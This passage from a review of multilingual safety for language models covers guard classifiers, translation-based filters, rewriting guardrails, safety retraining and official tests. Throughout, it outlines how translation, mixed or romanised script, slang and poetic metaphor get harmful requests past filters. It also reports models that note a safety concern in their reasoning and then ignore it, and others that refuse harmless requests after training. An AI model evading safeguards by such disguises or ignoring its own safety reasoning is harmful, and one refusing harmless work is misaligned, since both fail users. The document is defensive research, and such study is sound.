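| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

The gap expected by chance between the best and worst languages grows as researchers add languages and shrinks only slowly as they add requests. Kanepajs and colleagues, for example, used 100 requests of each kind in 24 languages. At an error rate of 10%, chance could produce a gap of around 11 points in a test of that size, or somewhat less if the same requests are difficult in every language.

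The usual way to estimate a margin of error for the gap between the highest and lowest rates is to resample the data many times and see how much the gap varies. This method fails because the gap can't be negative, so the resampled gaps are too large when the true gap is zero. In the simulations, intervals meant to contain the true gap 95% of the time never did so when it was zero, and did so only 64% to 76% of the time when it was 10 points.

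Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. It shuffles the results between languages thousands of times while keeping the number of cases in each language fixed. The average gap in the shuffled data is the gap expected from chance, and the real gap matters only if it is clearly larger. Sabadin and colleagues shuffled whole templates because statements built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together.

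| Gap between best and worst language | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, implicit hate missed | 68.6 points | 23.5 points |
| PolyGuard, implicit hate missed | 39.3 points | 12.7 points |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, look-alikes flagged | 11.2 points | 11.6 points |
| PolyGuard, look-alikes flagged | 12.3 points | 12.6 points |

PolyGuard's rates of missed hate differ between languages by far more than chance would produce, and the differences remain significant without Hindi. Its false-alarm rates differ no more than chance would produce. This weakens one of the paper's conclusions, that PolyGuard silences Arabic speakers most and, leaving Hindi aside, protects them least. The evidence for weaker protection is good, but Arabic's top false-alarm rate could easily be due to chance.

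A researcher needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800. These numbers apply separately to harmful and harmless items, and to each type of harm being compared. Few of the experiments on translated requests have close to this many cases for individual types of harm.

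### When the rules are in another language

Some guard models let the customer write the safety policy, so the language of the policy can matter as well as the language of the text. Mozilla tested this in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, with 30 questions that asylum seekers might ask a chatbot, in English and Farsi. Three chatbots answered the questions. Three classifiers then judged every answer once under an English policy and once under a Farsi policy with the same meaning.

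Glider, which scores answers from 0 to 4, changed its score by at least two points in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot. GPT-5 nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. FlowJudge, which scores from 1 to 5, changed its score by two points or more in at most 3.3% of cases.

FlowJudge's stability doesn't necessarily mean it is accurate. It gave nearly every answer a high score, and its scores were higher than those of a Farsi-speaking researcher, especially for answers in Farsi. A classifier that approves almost everything will be consistent across languages. Similarly, the word list had no false alarms in romanised Hindi because it flagged nothing.

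The rates for Glider are also uncertain because Mozilla's researchers ran it only once, and some of its scores might have changed on a second run with the same policy. They ran GPT-5 nano three times and averaged the results, but its rates also lack a comparison between runs with the same policy. Only one person provided the human scores.

However, Glider's explanations suggest that it handled Farsi poorly. Under the Farsi policy, it criticised an answer for misusing names that didn't appear in it, and in another case it treated a user as Syrian when the question gave no nationality. The researchers also describe a kind of harm that a general safety policy would probably miss in any language. Advising someone to contact their country's embassy is normally harmless, but for a political refugee it could lead to persecution, arrest or deportation.

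## Translating, rewriting and retraining as defences

A company whose safety classifier works well only in English can keep using it by translating each message into English and classifying the translation, a method known as translate-then-classify. This needs no labelled examples in other languages. It also needs no access to the model's activations, unlike the steering Kompella and Mahajan used to control refusal, so it works with a rented closed model. The drawback is that the filter checks the translation while the chatbot responds to the original message.

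### One message through a translating filter

Suppose the library adds such a filter, and a reader asks, "¿Cómo termina la novela?" A language detector labels the message as Spanish, a translator turns it into "How does the novel end?", and an English classifier checks that sentence against the library's rule. If the classifier flags it, the assistant declines. Otherwise, it answers the original Spanish message, and the filter translates and classifies the answer before the reader sees it.

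Mixed and romanised text can cause language detection, the first step, to fail. A detector that assigns one language to each message may label "Quick question, cómo termina the novel?" as English, so the system skips translation. It may also label romanised Hindi as the wrong language. The library could send every message to a translator that needs no language label, but the translator would still have to translate the mixed text correctly.

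Slang and dialect cause trouble at the second step. "¿Quién se cargó a Lady Venn?" is colloquial Spanish for "Who bumped off Lady Venn?", but the verb ordinarily means to load or carry. If the translator writes "Who carried Lady Venn?", the English text contains nothing for the classifier to flag. The assistant receives the original Spanish and, if it interprets the slang correctly, names the gardener as the killer.

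Idioms can cause the opposite error, making harmless text look harmful. A German reader who wants a novel "um die Zeit totzuschlagen" wants to kill time, but the word-for-word translation is "to beat time to death". Classifiers make such mistakes even without translation, as they did with the Singlish exaggeration about jumping onto the metro track, and literal translation makes them more likely.

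*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two European universities, lists mixed languages, unusual spelling and slurs with no English equivalent among the difficulties of detecting toxic text across languages. It doesn't measure how many errors each one causes, but it does measure how often safety-trained language models refuse to translate toxic comments. When a model refuses, the classifier receives the refusal instead of a translation and may label the comment non-toxic. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training in translation, it refused less often in every language.

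A simpler safeguard is to treat a refusal as a warning. *CultureGuard* (2025), which describes a multilingual guard model, did something similar when it used general language models as classifiers. If a model refused to categorise a text for safety reasons, the paper counted the text as flagged.

Translating only part of a conversation can also change a guard's verdicts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take. They translated the user's request into five languages and left everything else in English. Most of the small guards changed more verdicts after translation than after a change in spacing alone. One Turkish request raised the share of steps that one guard blocked from 12% to 92%. The extra changes tended to occur where the agent's own notes repeated the request in English,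 so the guards may have been reacting to the mismatch between the two.

The leading models' verdicts barely changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts didn't change at all, but they were also the same when the researchers withheld the request, so they apparently didn't depend on it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger didn't test whether translating the request back into English would make the other guards' verdicts more stable. The result is a reason for the library to translate both the question and the answer before a classifier compares them. This is awkward for a filter that rechecks an answer as it is generated, because each check may need a new translation.

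The library could instead give the assistant the same English translation that the filter reads. Translation errors would then also spoil ordinary readers' answers. The assistant might also become better at following harmful requests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that when two small open models didn't refuse long role-play requests, their answers were less harmful outside English, probably because they followed the instructions less competently. Translating requests into English would remove that accidental protection, but the model's English safety training would also apply.

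### How the errors add up

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of translations keep the meaning that matters. The classifier catches 95% of harmful requests whose meaning survives and 30% of the rest, since even a garbled translation may contain an alarming word. The share it catches is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82.

| Per 1,000 harmful requests | Number | Caught | Missed |
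|---|---|---|---|
| Translation keeps the meaning | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Translation loses the meaning | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 180 |

Bad translations account for more than three quarters of the misses. Raising the share of good translations from 80% to 90% would catch another 65 requests, while raising the classifier's catch rate from 95% to 99% would catch only 32 more. Some of the 140 requests missed through bad translation will do no harm, because the assistant doesn't understand them either. But if the assistant handles the language better than the translator does, it will be able to answer most of them, so a weak translator is a poor safeguard for a strong chatbot.

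False alarms are a separate problem. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the filter flags 5% of the harmless ones, a million messages produce 820 correct flags and 49,950 wrong ones, so only 1.6% of the flags are correct. A translator that always kept the meaning of harmful requests would raise this to 1.9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 14%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the library would do better to send flagged messages to a slower second check than to block them.

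### Translation compared with native classifiers

*Translate, then Detect* is the most direct comparison of the two approaches. The researchers collected toxic and harmless comments in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people, and compared the systems' ranking scores.

Translating text into English before classifying it worked better than classifying the original in 13 of 16 languages when the native or multilingual classifier had been trained on a different kind of text. This is usually the case when a company downloads a ready-made classifier. For seven languages, there was also a classifier trained on the same kind of comments as the test, and translation beat it in only three.

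The first comparison is somewhat biased towards translation because, for each language, the researchers took the best combination of four translators and several English classifiers, which gave translation more chances to score well by luck. But when they used one fixed classifier for both approaches, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

With fixed classifiers, translation brought larger gains in languages with more text online and better translators. Translating text before classifying it could therefore raise average performance while widening the gap between well-served and poorly served languages. But Llama 3.1 8B, used as the judge, did better on translations than on the originals in six of seven low-resource languages. Even a weak translation may be easier to judge than text in a language the model handles poorly.

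These results may not apply fully to chatbots. Toxic comments often contain openly abusive words, while a harmful request can be polite. The dedicated classifiers were also small models of an older type, and a recent multilingual guard model would be harder to outperform. *CultureGuard* shows how much multilingual training can add. Its basic multilingual version averaged 81.7, compared with 64.2 for an English-trained guard built on the same underlying model. Both were tested on untranslated text, so the comparison doesn't show how the English-trained guard would have done if the text had been translated into English first.

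There are still good practical reasons to use translation. It is inexpensive and works with whatever English filter a company already has. If the company changes its rules, it has to update one classifier instead of twenty. An English-speaking moderator can also read what the filter flagged. Improving the translator also improves the system, without new safety training.

Translators have become good at handling jailbreak prompts. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, a judge model rated 99.7% of jailbreak prompts translated from English into other languages as keeping their intent. A filter will probably be less accurate because it has to translate into English, often from slang and misspelled text.

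A company can also run both kinds of classifier and block a message if either flags it, but it will then get false alarms from both.

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a filter that needs neither translation nor training. It converts a message in any language into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares that list with the lists for a fixed set of English attacks. The filter reduced the number of successful jailbreaks. It recognised standard attacks well but was unreliable on varied or deliberately reworded ones.

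### Rewriting a request in plain words

Translation is a weak defence against metaphor because a faithful translator keeps the figure of speech. "¿De quién son las manos que ninguna lluvia lavará?" becomes "Whose are the hands that no rain will wash?", and the English classifier still has to connect the hands with guilt. Many of the poems that Bisconti and colleagues tested were already in English, so translating into English would have left them unchanged.

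What the filter needs is a plain statement of the request, such as "Who is the murderer?" Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, built a filter on this idea, which they call a structure-rewriting guardrail. It works in three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the user's message as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The chatbot responds to the rewritten version.
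3. If the chatbot refuses, the user gets the refusal. If it doesn't, the chatbot answers the original message.

The method puts the request into the form that the chatbot's existing safety training covers best. It can work even if the same model rewrites and answers the request, because a model may understand a disguised request but not recognise it as harmful while answering. In the romanised Arabic experiments, models likewise began refusing again once they had decoded the text.

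Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail on GPT-4o, hiding requests with the two image-based disguises that had worked best against that model. The guardrail cut unsafe responses from 44% to 6% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative, had an unsafe-response rate of 7% but refused 42% of harmless requests.

The guardrail is promising for figurative language, but Broomfield and colleagues didn't test it on metaphor, verse or translated requests. Words in an image usually have one correct reading, but a poem may have several, and the rewriter has to choose one. If a student asks, "Why does the rain in chapter one never wash anything clean?", the rewriter might mistake a question about imagery for one about the culprit. The false-alarm test used only 90 harmless tasks, put into the same image forms, so it is weak evidence of how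 many harmless poems the guardrail would block.

If the rewriter misses the hidden meaning, the chatbot answers the original message as it would have without the guardrail. The design can therefore only add refusals, which limits the damage from a bad rewrite. It needs extra computation, because every accepted message takes one call to the rewriter and two to the chatbot. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the chatbot, so the company can't save much computation by using a small one.

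### Checking the answer

When the assistant answers a poem in plain prose, as models often do, an output filter can check the reply without interpreting the metaphor. A reply in Spanish still has to be translated first or checked with a Spanish classifier.

Answers aren't always easier to classify than requests. On *CultureGuard*'s multilingual test, the English-trained guard scored 63.9 on requests and 79.0 on answers, but Llama Guard 4 scored 67.5 on requests and 57.8 on answers. A company that adds an output check needs to test it separately in each language.

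*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to check its own answer before replying. The model summarises the answer it is about to give and judges whether that summary breaks the safety policy. For the question about rain, the summary might be "I will name the gardener as the murderer", which states the forbidden content outright. This could also work for translated requests if the model writes an accurate summary.

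The method could be weaker against disguised requests because the instruction used during reinforcement learning tells the model to answer directly if a question raises no safety concerns. A model that classifies a disguised request as a harmless riddle about rain could skip the safety check. A separate output filter that examines every answer doesn't depend on the model's classification of the request.

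### Training on translated data

A filter around the model leaves the model unchanged, but developers can also extend the model's safety training to more languages. The cheapest way is to translate their English examples. However, a language model used as the translator may refuse to translate harmful requests, just as it may refuse to translate toxic comments for a classifier.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoided such refusals by replacing the harmful phrases with placeholders before translation and filling these in afterwards. They could fill the same placeholder with a harmful phrase, a harmless one or a local name. For example, "Tell me who the murderer is" might be paired with the harmless "Tell me who the author is". They expanded 2,500 English requests into a collection in 44 languages and kept the material from 500 of those requests for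 testing.

They then trained four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions. In a second stage, they trained each model to prefer the better of its own answers. The table compares the original models with the models after each stage, using requests translated into 60 languages from a separate English set.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless twins refused | Maths score |
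|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All four models became safer, and both Apertus models also refused fewer harmless requests. Olmo, however, went from refusing almost none of the harmless twins to a fifth of them. The second stage mattered a lot for Llama, which had refused 14.1% of the twins after the first stage. These refusal rates may overstate the problem, because safety experts reviewing a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

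Maths scores fell by 7 to 16 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instructions in the training mix caused the drop, so a better mix might avoid much of it.

The safety gains may also be smaller on other kinds of prompts. The same pipeline produced both the training data and the test in the table, though from different English requests. On a multilingual toxicity test made by other researchers, two of the four models improved and two got slightly worse.

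The training helped almost as much in languages it didn't include. This gives some support to the approach of Bansal and Mishra, who trained their guard model on 13 languages to cover 100. In the earlier experiment on Llama 2, translated safety examples helped much less in low-resource languages. The improvement may be because newer models handle more languages, or because the new dataset is far larger and more varied.

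Developers of guard models also use translated data, and their choices determine which forms of a language the guard learns. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a pipeline that translates each harmful example together with a matched harmless one, so that the classifier can't learn to treat a language as a sign of danger. The pipeline's instructions require Hindi in its native script and rule out Latin letters, so the translated data will contain none of the romanised Hindi that many people type. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) filtered out translations whose meaning had changed and gave attacks in rarer languages more weight in training. Both steps should help with badly translated or scarce data, but neither adds forms of writing that the translator never produces.

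### Data that a model writes for itself

Deng and colleagues needed even less material. They had ChatGPT generate 50 English pairs of requests and answers, 30% of them about unsafe requests, and translate them into nine languages. Training ChatGPT on all 500 pairs reduced its rate of unsafe responses from 10.19% to 3.95% on plain translations, and from 80.92% to 60.00% on translations combined with the English instruction designed to defeat safety training.

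They also varied the share of safety examples and measured usefulness as average accuracy on two multilingual tests of reasoning.

| Safety examples in the training data | Safe answers, plain translations | Safe answers, with the added instruction | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
| 30% | 93.0% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| 70% | 95.3% | 69.0% | 40.8% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 35.3% |

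For plain translations, the first 30% of safety examples brought most of the gain. Against the added instruction, 30% worked no better than none, so something other than the safety examples may have caused the fall from 81% to 60% in the main experiment. Using more safety examples did help, but it made the model even less useful.

Deng and colleagues suggest that usefulness fell because most of the generated answers were just refusals with a brief reason. In one of the two usefulness tests, the model chooses among three options. The version trained only on safety examples scored 23.3%, below the 33% expected from guessing, probably because it refused some harmless questions or failed to give a valid answer. Each test had only 180 questions, so the smaller differences in the table are unreliable.

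### Native and figurative examples

Examples translated from English mostly cover the harms that English speakers thought of. Kanepajs and colleagues cite a study by Cohere For AI in which 900 human-written prompts, half of them requiring local knowledge, cut the rate of successful attacks by more than half. They estimate that writing such prompts for all 24 official EU languages would cost a small fraction of the more than $100 million needed to develop a leading model.

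Neuwinger and colleagues compared harmful requests containing local names with otherwise identical requests containing generic phrases. The two versions got past the models about equally often, but of the requests that succeeded in either version, only 40% to 45% succeeded in both. A developer who trains and tests only on generic translations would therefore miss many of the failures that involve local groups or events. A language model chose the local names, so native writers might well find others.

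The same reasoning applies to verse. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 harmless instructions in the style of lists or poems. Such training can weaken a model's refusals, so they added 50 safety examples in various styles. Only examples in the matching style fully preserved the model's safety, especially for poems. This suggests that refusals learned from prose don't carry over well to verse, and that a few examples in verse may be enough. But the experiment tested whether a model keeps its existing safety during further training, not whether it becomes harder to fool with metaphors. Such training would also need harmless poems, to limit needless refusals.

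### Telling a model to think in English

The simplest defence is to change the prompt, which requires no training or extra software. *All Languages Matter* tested a prompt telling ChatGPT to think in English and then reply in the user's language, so that its English safety training would influence the answer. Across four languages and three difficult kinds of request, the share of unsafe answers fell from 16.8% to 9.7%.

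| Language | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15.2% | 7.7% |
| Russian | 13.0% | 2.7% |
| Japanese | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| French | 15.4% | 8.1% |

The drop in Japanese is small enough to be due to chance. The experiment used a 2023 model and didn't measure whether the model's ordinary answers got worse. Kanepajs and colleagues warn that thinking in English can make a model less effective where the answer depends on the language or local context.

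Research on newer reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, offers evidence both for and against translating prompts into English. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that these models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question. But they sometimes mistranslate the question and make errors they would probably have avoided in the original language. A model that mistranslates "¿Quién se cargó a Lady Venn?" could fail to recognise the request as forbidden, just as a translating filter could.

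*ACTR* (2026), which proposes a training method for multilingual reasoning models, also notes that a model can identify a safety concern in its reasoning and then ignore it in its final answer. Developers testing this defence therefore have to check both the English reasoning and the reply in the user's language.

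## Surveys, official tests and deployed systems

Outsiders can rarely see whether a company has tested its safeguards on prompts in Hindi, Hausa or verse. The public evidence comes mainly from research papers, government tests and the reports developers publish with new models. It reveals more about which languages people study and test than about how safe the models are in those languages.

### Which languages researchers study

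Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, collected nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. They discarded 28% as unrelated to language model safety and recorded which languages the rest covered.

| Year | Papers on English only | Papers on other or several languages | Share of the second group |
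|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

They conclude that the gap between English and other languages is growing. It did grow in absolute numbers, from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But the share of papers that look beyond English hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, while the field more than quadrupled in size. The counts are more consistent with a lasting imbalance than with a growing concentration on English.

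Papers that cover languages other than English rarely study any one of them closely. Chinese is the second most studied language, with about a tenth as many papers as English, and most others appear mainly in large multilingual comparisons. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages. About half of the English-only papers never name the language they studied, so readers could easily assume the results apply to every language.

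The selection would exclude a paper on hate speech that never uses the word "safe" in its abstract, and anything published at a general machine-learning conference.

Yong and colleagues also use scores from *All Languages Matter* to show how averages can mislead. Across ten languages, ChatGPT averaged 85.6 for harmlessness and Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82.2. But ChatGPT's lowest score was 62.6, in Bengali, where PaLM-2 scored 78.1. PaLM-2's lowest score in any of the languages was 70.1. A company with Bengali-speaking users would have chosen the wrong model if it had compared only the averages. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3 and scored 18.4 in Bengali.

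Three reviews from 2026 examine the tests themselves. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) covers 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025. Their datasets include 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while some languages appear in only one. The review sorts languages into six classes by how many digital resources they have. About 90% of the datasets include a language from the top class, and about 8% include one from the bottom class. The 8% overstates coverage of the bottom class, because a dataset counts even if it includes only one such language.

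Only 30% of the datasets explicitly include adversarial examples, such as jailbreak prompts or code-switching attacks. Many papers give no information either way. Passing one of these tests may therefore show only that a model refuses plainly worded requests.

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, or standard test sets. Of these, 27 concern safety, and only 7 of those focus on low-resource languages. Mustafa and Wu distinguish a shortage of text in a language from a shortage of tests for it, because a language can have one without the other. Researchers often class Bengali as low-resource, but it now has its own safety tests. The languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indigenous languages of the Americas, have almost none.

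Nine of the ten general-ability benchmarks in the review focus on low-resource languages, and Mustafa and Wu infer that collecting text from native speakers is more common in that field than in safety research. But they included those ten as examples of method, so the comparison is weak evidence about either field as a whole. Of the 37 benchmarks, eight use only text by native writers, two use only translations from English, and two use only machine-generated text. The other 25 mix these sources.

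They also scored every benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine features, such as whether it covers dialects and mixed languages. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two authors' scores matched 51% of the time and were within one point of each other 92% of the time. Random scoring on this scale would produce scores within one point 78% of the time. The scores of individual benchmarks are therefore rough, and the simple counts are more dependable.

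Lemofouet and colleagues narrowed about 1,500 papers to 50 on low-resource languages, using Claude Sonnet for part of the screening. They found that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions. They also describe a risk for companies that adapt an open model to a local language. In a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan, further training on a new language weakened a model's safety training even when all the new examples were harmless. A company that trains a model on Hausa to make it more useful to Hausa speakers could therefore also make it less safe for them.

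Several of the reviews cover the same test sets, including MultiJail and PolyGuard's. Agreement among the reviews is good evidence about what researchers have studied, but it can't show how often a model fails in a language nobody has tested.

### The safety institutes' joint test

Governments have run one of the larger tests of this kind. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The full report is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026).

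The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They started from 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, and produced more than 6,000 new translations, which native speakers checked. A judge model and human annotators both labelled the answers, and the human label was used when the two differed.

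The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of answers that were both safe and relevant. It averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other (the report doesn't say which is which). Most languages scored slightly lower than English, and all were within roughly 10% to 15% of it. Because answers had to be relevant, a low rate can reflect poor command of a language as well as weak safeguards. In one Telugu example, the model answered a question about someone's parents with confused text about film stars, half of it in English.

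Protection also varied by type of harm. It was weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages, scoring about 8 and 14 percentage points below the best language.

The test format probably lowered the jailbreak scores. Many of the prompts try to override a system's instructions, which normally arrive separately from the user's message. The institutes put both into a single message, which made it hard for the assistant to tell the instructions from the attempt to override them. They used this format for every language, so it doesn't readily explain the differences between languages.

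The institutes also wanted to know whether a judge model can replace human annotators outside English.

| Language | Labels on which the judge model and people differed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

In Japanese, the judge and the annotators disagreed on a share of answers larger than the gap between English and the other languages. The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that gave harmful help because it opened with a warning. Mistakes in the opposite direction would partly offset these in an average, but a test that relied on this judge alone would probably still have made the models look safer than they were. This is a problem for many of the experiments with translated requests, whose judge models had been checked only on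 small samples or in a few languages.

Resource level doesn't predict the judge's reliability here, since Japanese is a high-resource language and Kiswahili isn't. Some of the variation may come from the annotators. Most languages had few of them, each institute labelled its own languages, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some of the harmful prompts harmless. The Cantonese test also left out the jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disagreement in every other language except English, so its low figure isn't comparable with the rest.

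Annotators noticed that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, the models sometimes ignored the harmful request and described a legal alternative. A test that counts refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" would miss these responses.

The institutes ran most of the tests only once, and the two models were already behind the leading ones. Vij and colleagues present the exercise mainly as a trial of methods. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how the network later used those methods on AI agents. The agent tests covered English and eight other languages, used two judge models instead of one, and translated the judges' instructions as well as the tasks.

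### What developers promise and publish

Yong and colleagues also reviewed the developer reports available for 24 of the top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) in several languages. The other developers may have done this work without reporting it.

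The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since given a similar account. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks, states that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages" and, when it does, covers only a handful of high-resource ones. The brief names no companies and gives no figures for this, but an industry body has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

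The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the models, from the classifiers around them, or from both. Experiments on open models and separate guard models have found weaknesses in both. But tests of a finished product show only the combined result, so the Forum recommends that developers test the model and the product separately. It also recommends reporting results by language, script and type of harm instead of as a single score, and checking judge models in each language before relying on them.

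No developer can test 7,000 languages in depth. The Forum suggests full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum standard for low-resource ones. It adds that jailbreak tests should cover more languages than these tiers imply, because an attacker can choose any language, however few people use it.

For weapons and cyberattacks, the Forum wants tests to measure how much a model adds to what the user could have done without it. That amount also depends on the user's language. If a search in one language turns up little on a technical subject, the same answer may help speakers of that language more than it would help English speakers. Testers would therefore need to know what someone can already find in each language. The tests are sensitive, and sending them to translators or translation software makes a leak more likely. The Forum advises developers to keep them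 private, which is another reason a missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran the test.

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a set of voluntary company pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on 19 February 2026, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). One commitment is about evaluating AI systems across languages and cultures, and the other is about measuring how people use AI in the economy. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes both as voluntary. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies involved, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI.

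In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), who work for research and advocacy groups, call the language commitment the first of its kind but warn that it could become a box-ticking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results and allow tests by researchers the companies haven't chosen. Their concern seems justified, because a promise to evaluate models in more languages doesn't necessarily cover safety. A company could test general knowledge in Tamil without checking whether the model refuses harmful requests in that language.

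Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes refusal tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The company sent the model harmful and harmless requests covering 16 areas of its usage policy, both without any instructions and with the instructions used on claude.ai. Neither test included the extra safeguards that protect the released product.

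| Model | Unsafe answers, no instructions | Unsafe answers, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Anthropic gives these rates only for all seven languages combined. If each language had the same number of requests, 5.33% could mean 5.33% in every language, or 1% in six of them and 31% in the seventh. The claude.ai figure is more informative because, on the same assumption, the rate in one language would be only about 3.3% even if every unsafe answer had been in that language. The 0% rate for refused harmless requests means that the model refused none in any of the seven.

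These are good results for plain requests in widely used languages. But none of the seven is low-resource, and the test description doesn't mention romanised or mixed text. Anthropic could presumably calculate the rates by language from its existing results, so publishing them would take little work.

The company's reviewers also noticed that, in longer conversations, the model was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had seen a similar weakness in Claude Opus 5 when users framed requests as fiction or role-play. These observations are qualitative, so they can't be compared with the rates that Galisai and colleagues reported for literary and scholarly rewriting.

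OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) groups its refusal and jailbreak tests by type of harm, and the accompanying text doesn't mention the language of the requests. The refusal tests use difficult examples from real conversations, so they probably include some in languages other than English. For the jailbreak tests, OpenAI had other AI models write the attacks. Half of the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, which is a sensible way to test resistance to unfamiliar attacks. A reader can't tell whether the attackers tried translation or verse, or how often either worked.

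### Moderation on social media

Social media companies were using automated filters in many languages before today's chatbots existed. Sabadin and colleagues cite two investigations of moderation failures. In a 2018 report commissioned by Facebook, the consultancy BSR concluded that Facebook hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that during the conflict in northern Ethiopia, Meta's moderation systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting the Tigrayan community, while its algorithms spread that content further.

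Sabadin and colleagues point out that in both cases the people most exposed were those whose languages the systems served least. This fits the evidence on guard models, which do a similar job, but it doesn't show that poor classifiers caused the failures. Harmful posts could spread even with a perfect classifier if a company employs too few people who read the language, responds slowly to complaints or ranks posts in a way that rewards anger.

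The comparison between social networks and chatbots is inexact because a social network can show one person's harmful post to millions, while a chatbot writes the harmful text itself, usually for one reader. A chatbot can also refuse to write it, which adds a layer of protection that social networks lack. But chatbots can also give wrong answers in a particular language without anyone meaning harm. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A safety filter might miss this because neither the question nor the answer looks dangerous to someone who doesn't know the products.

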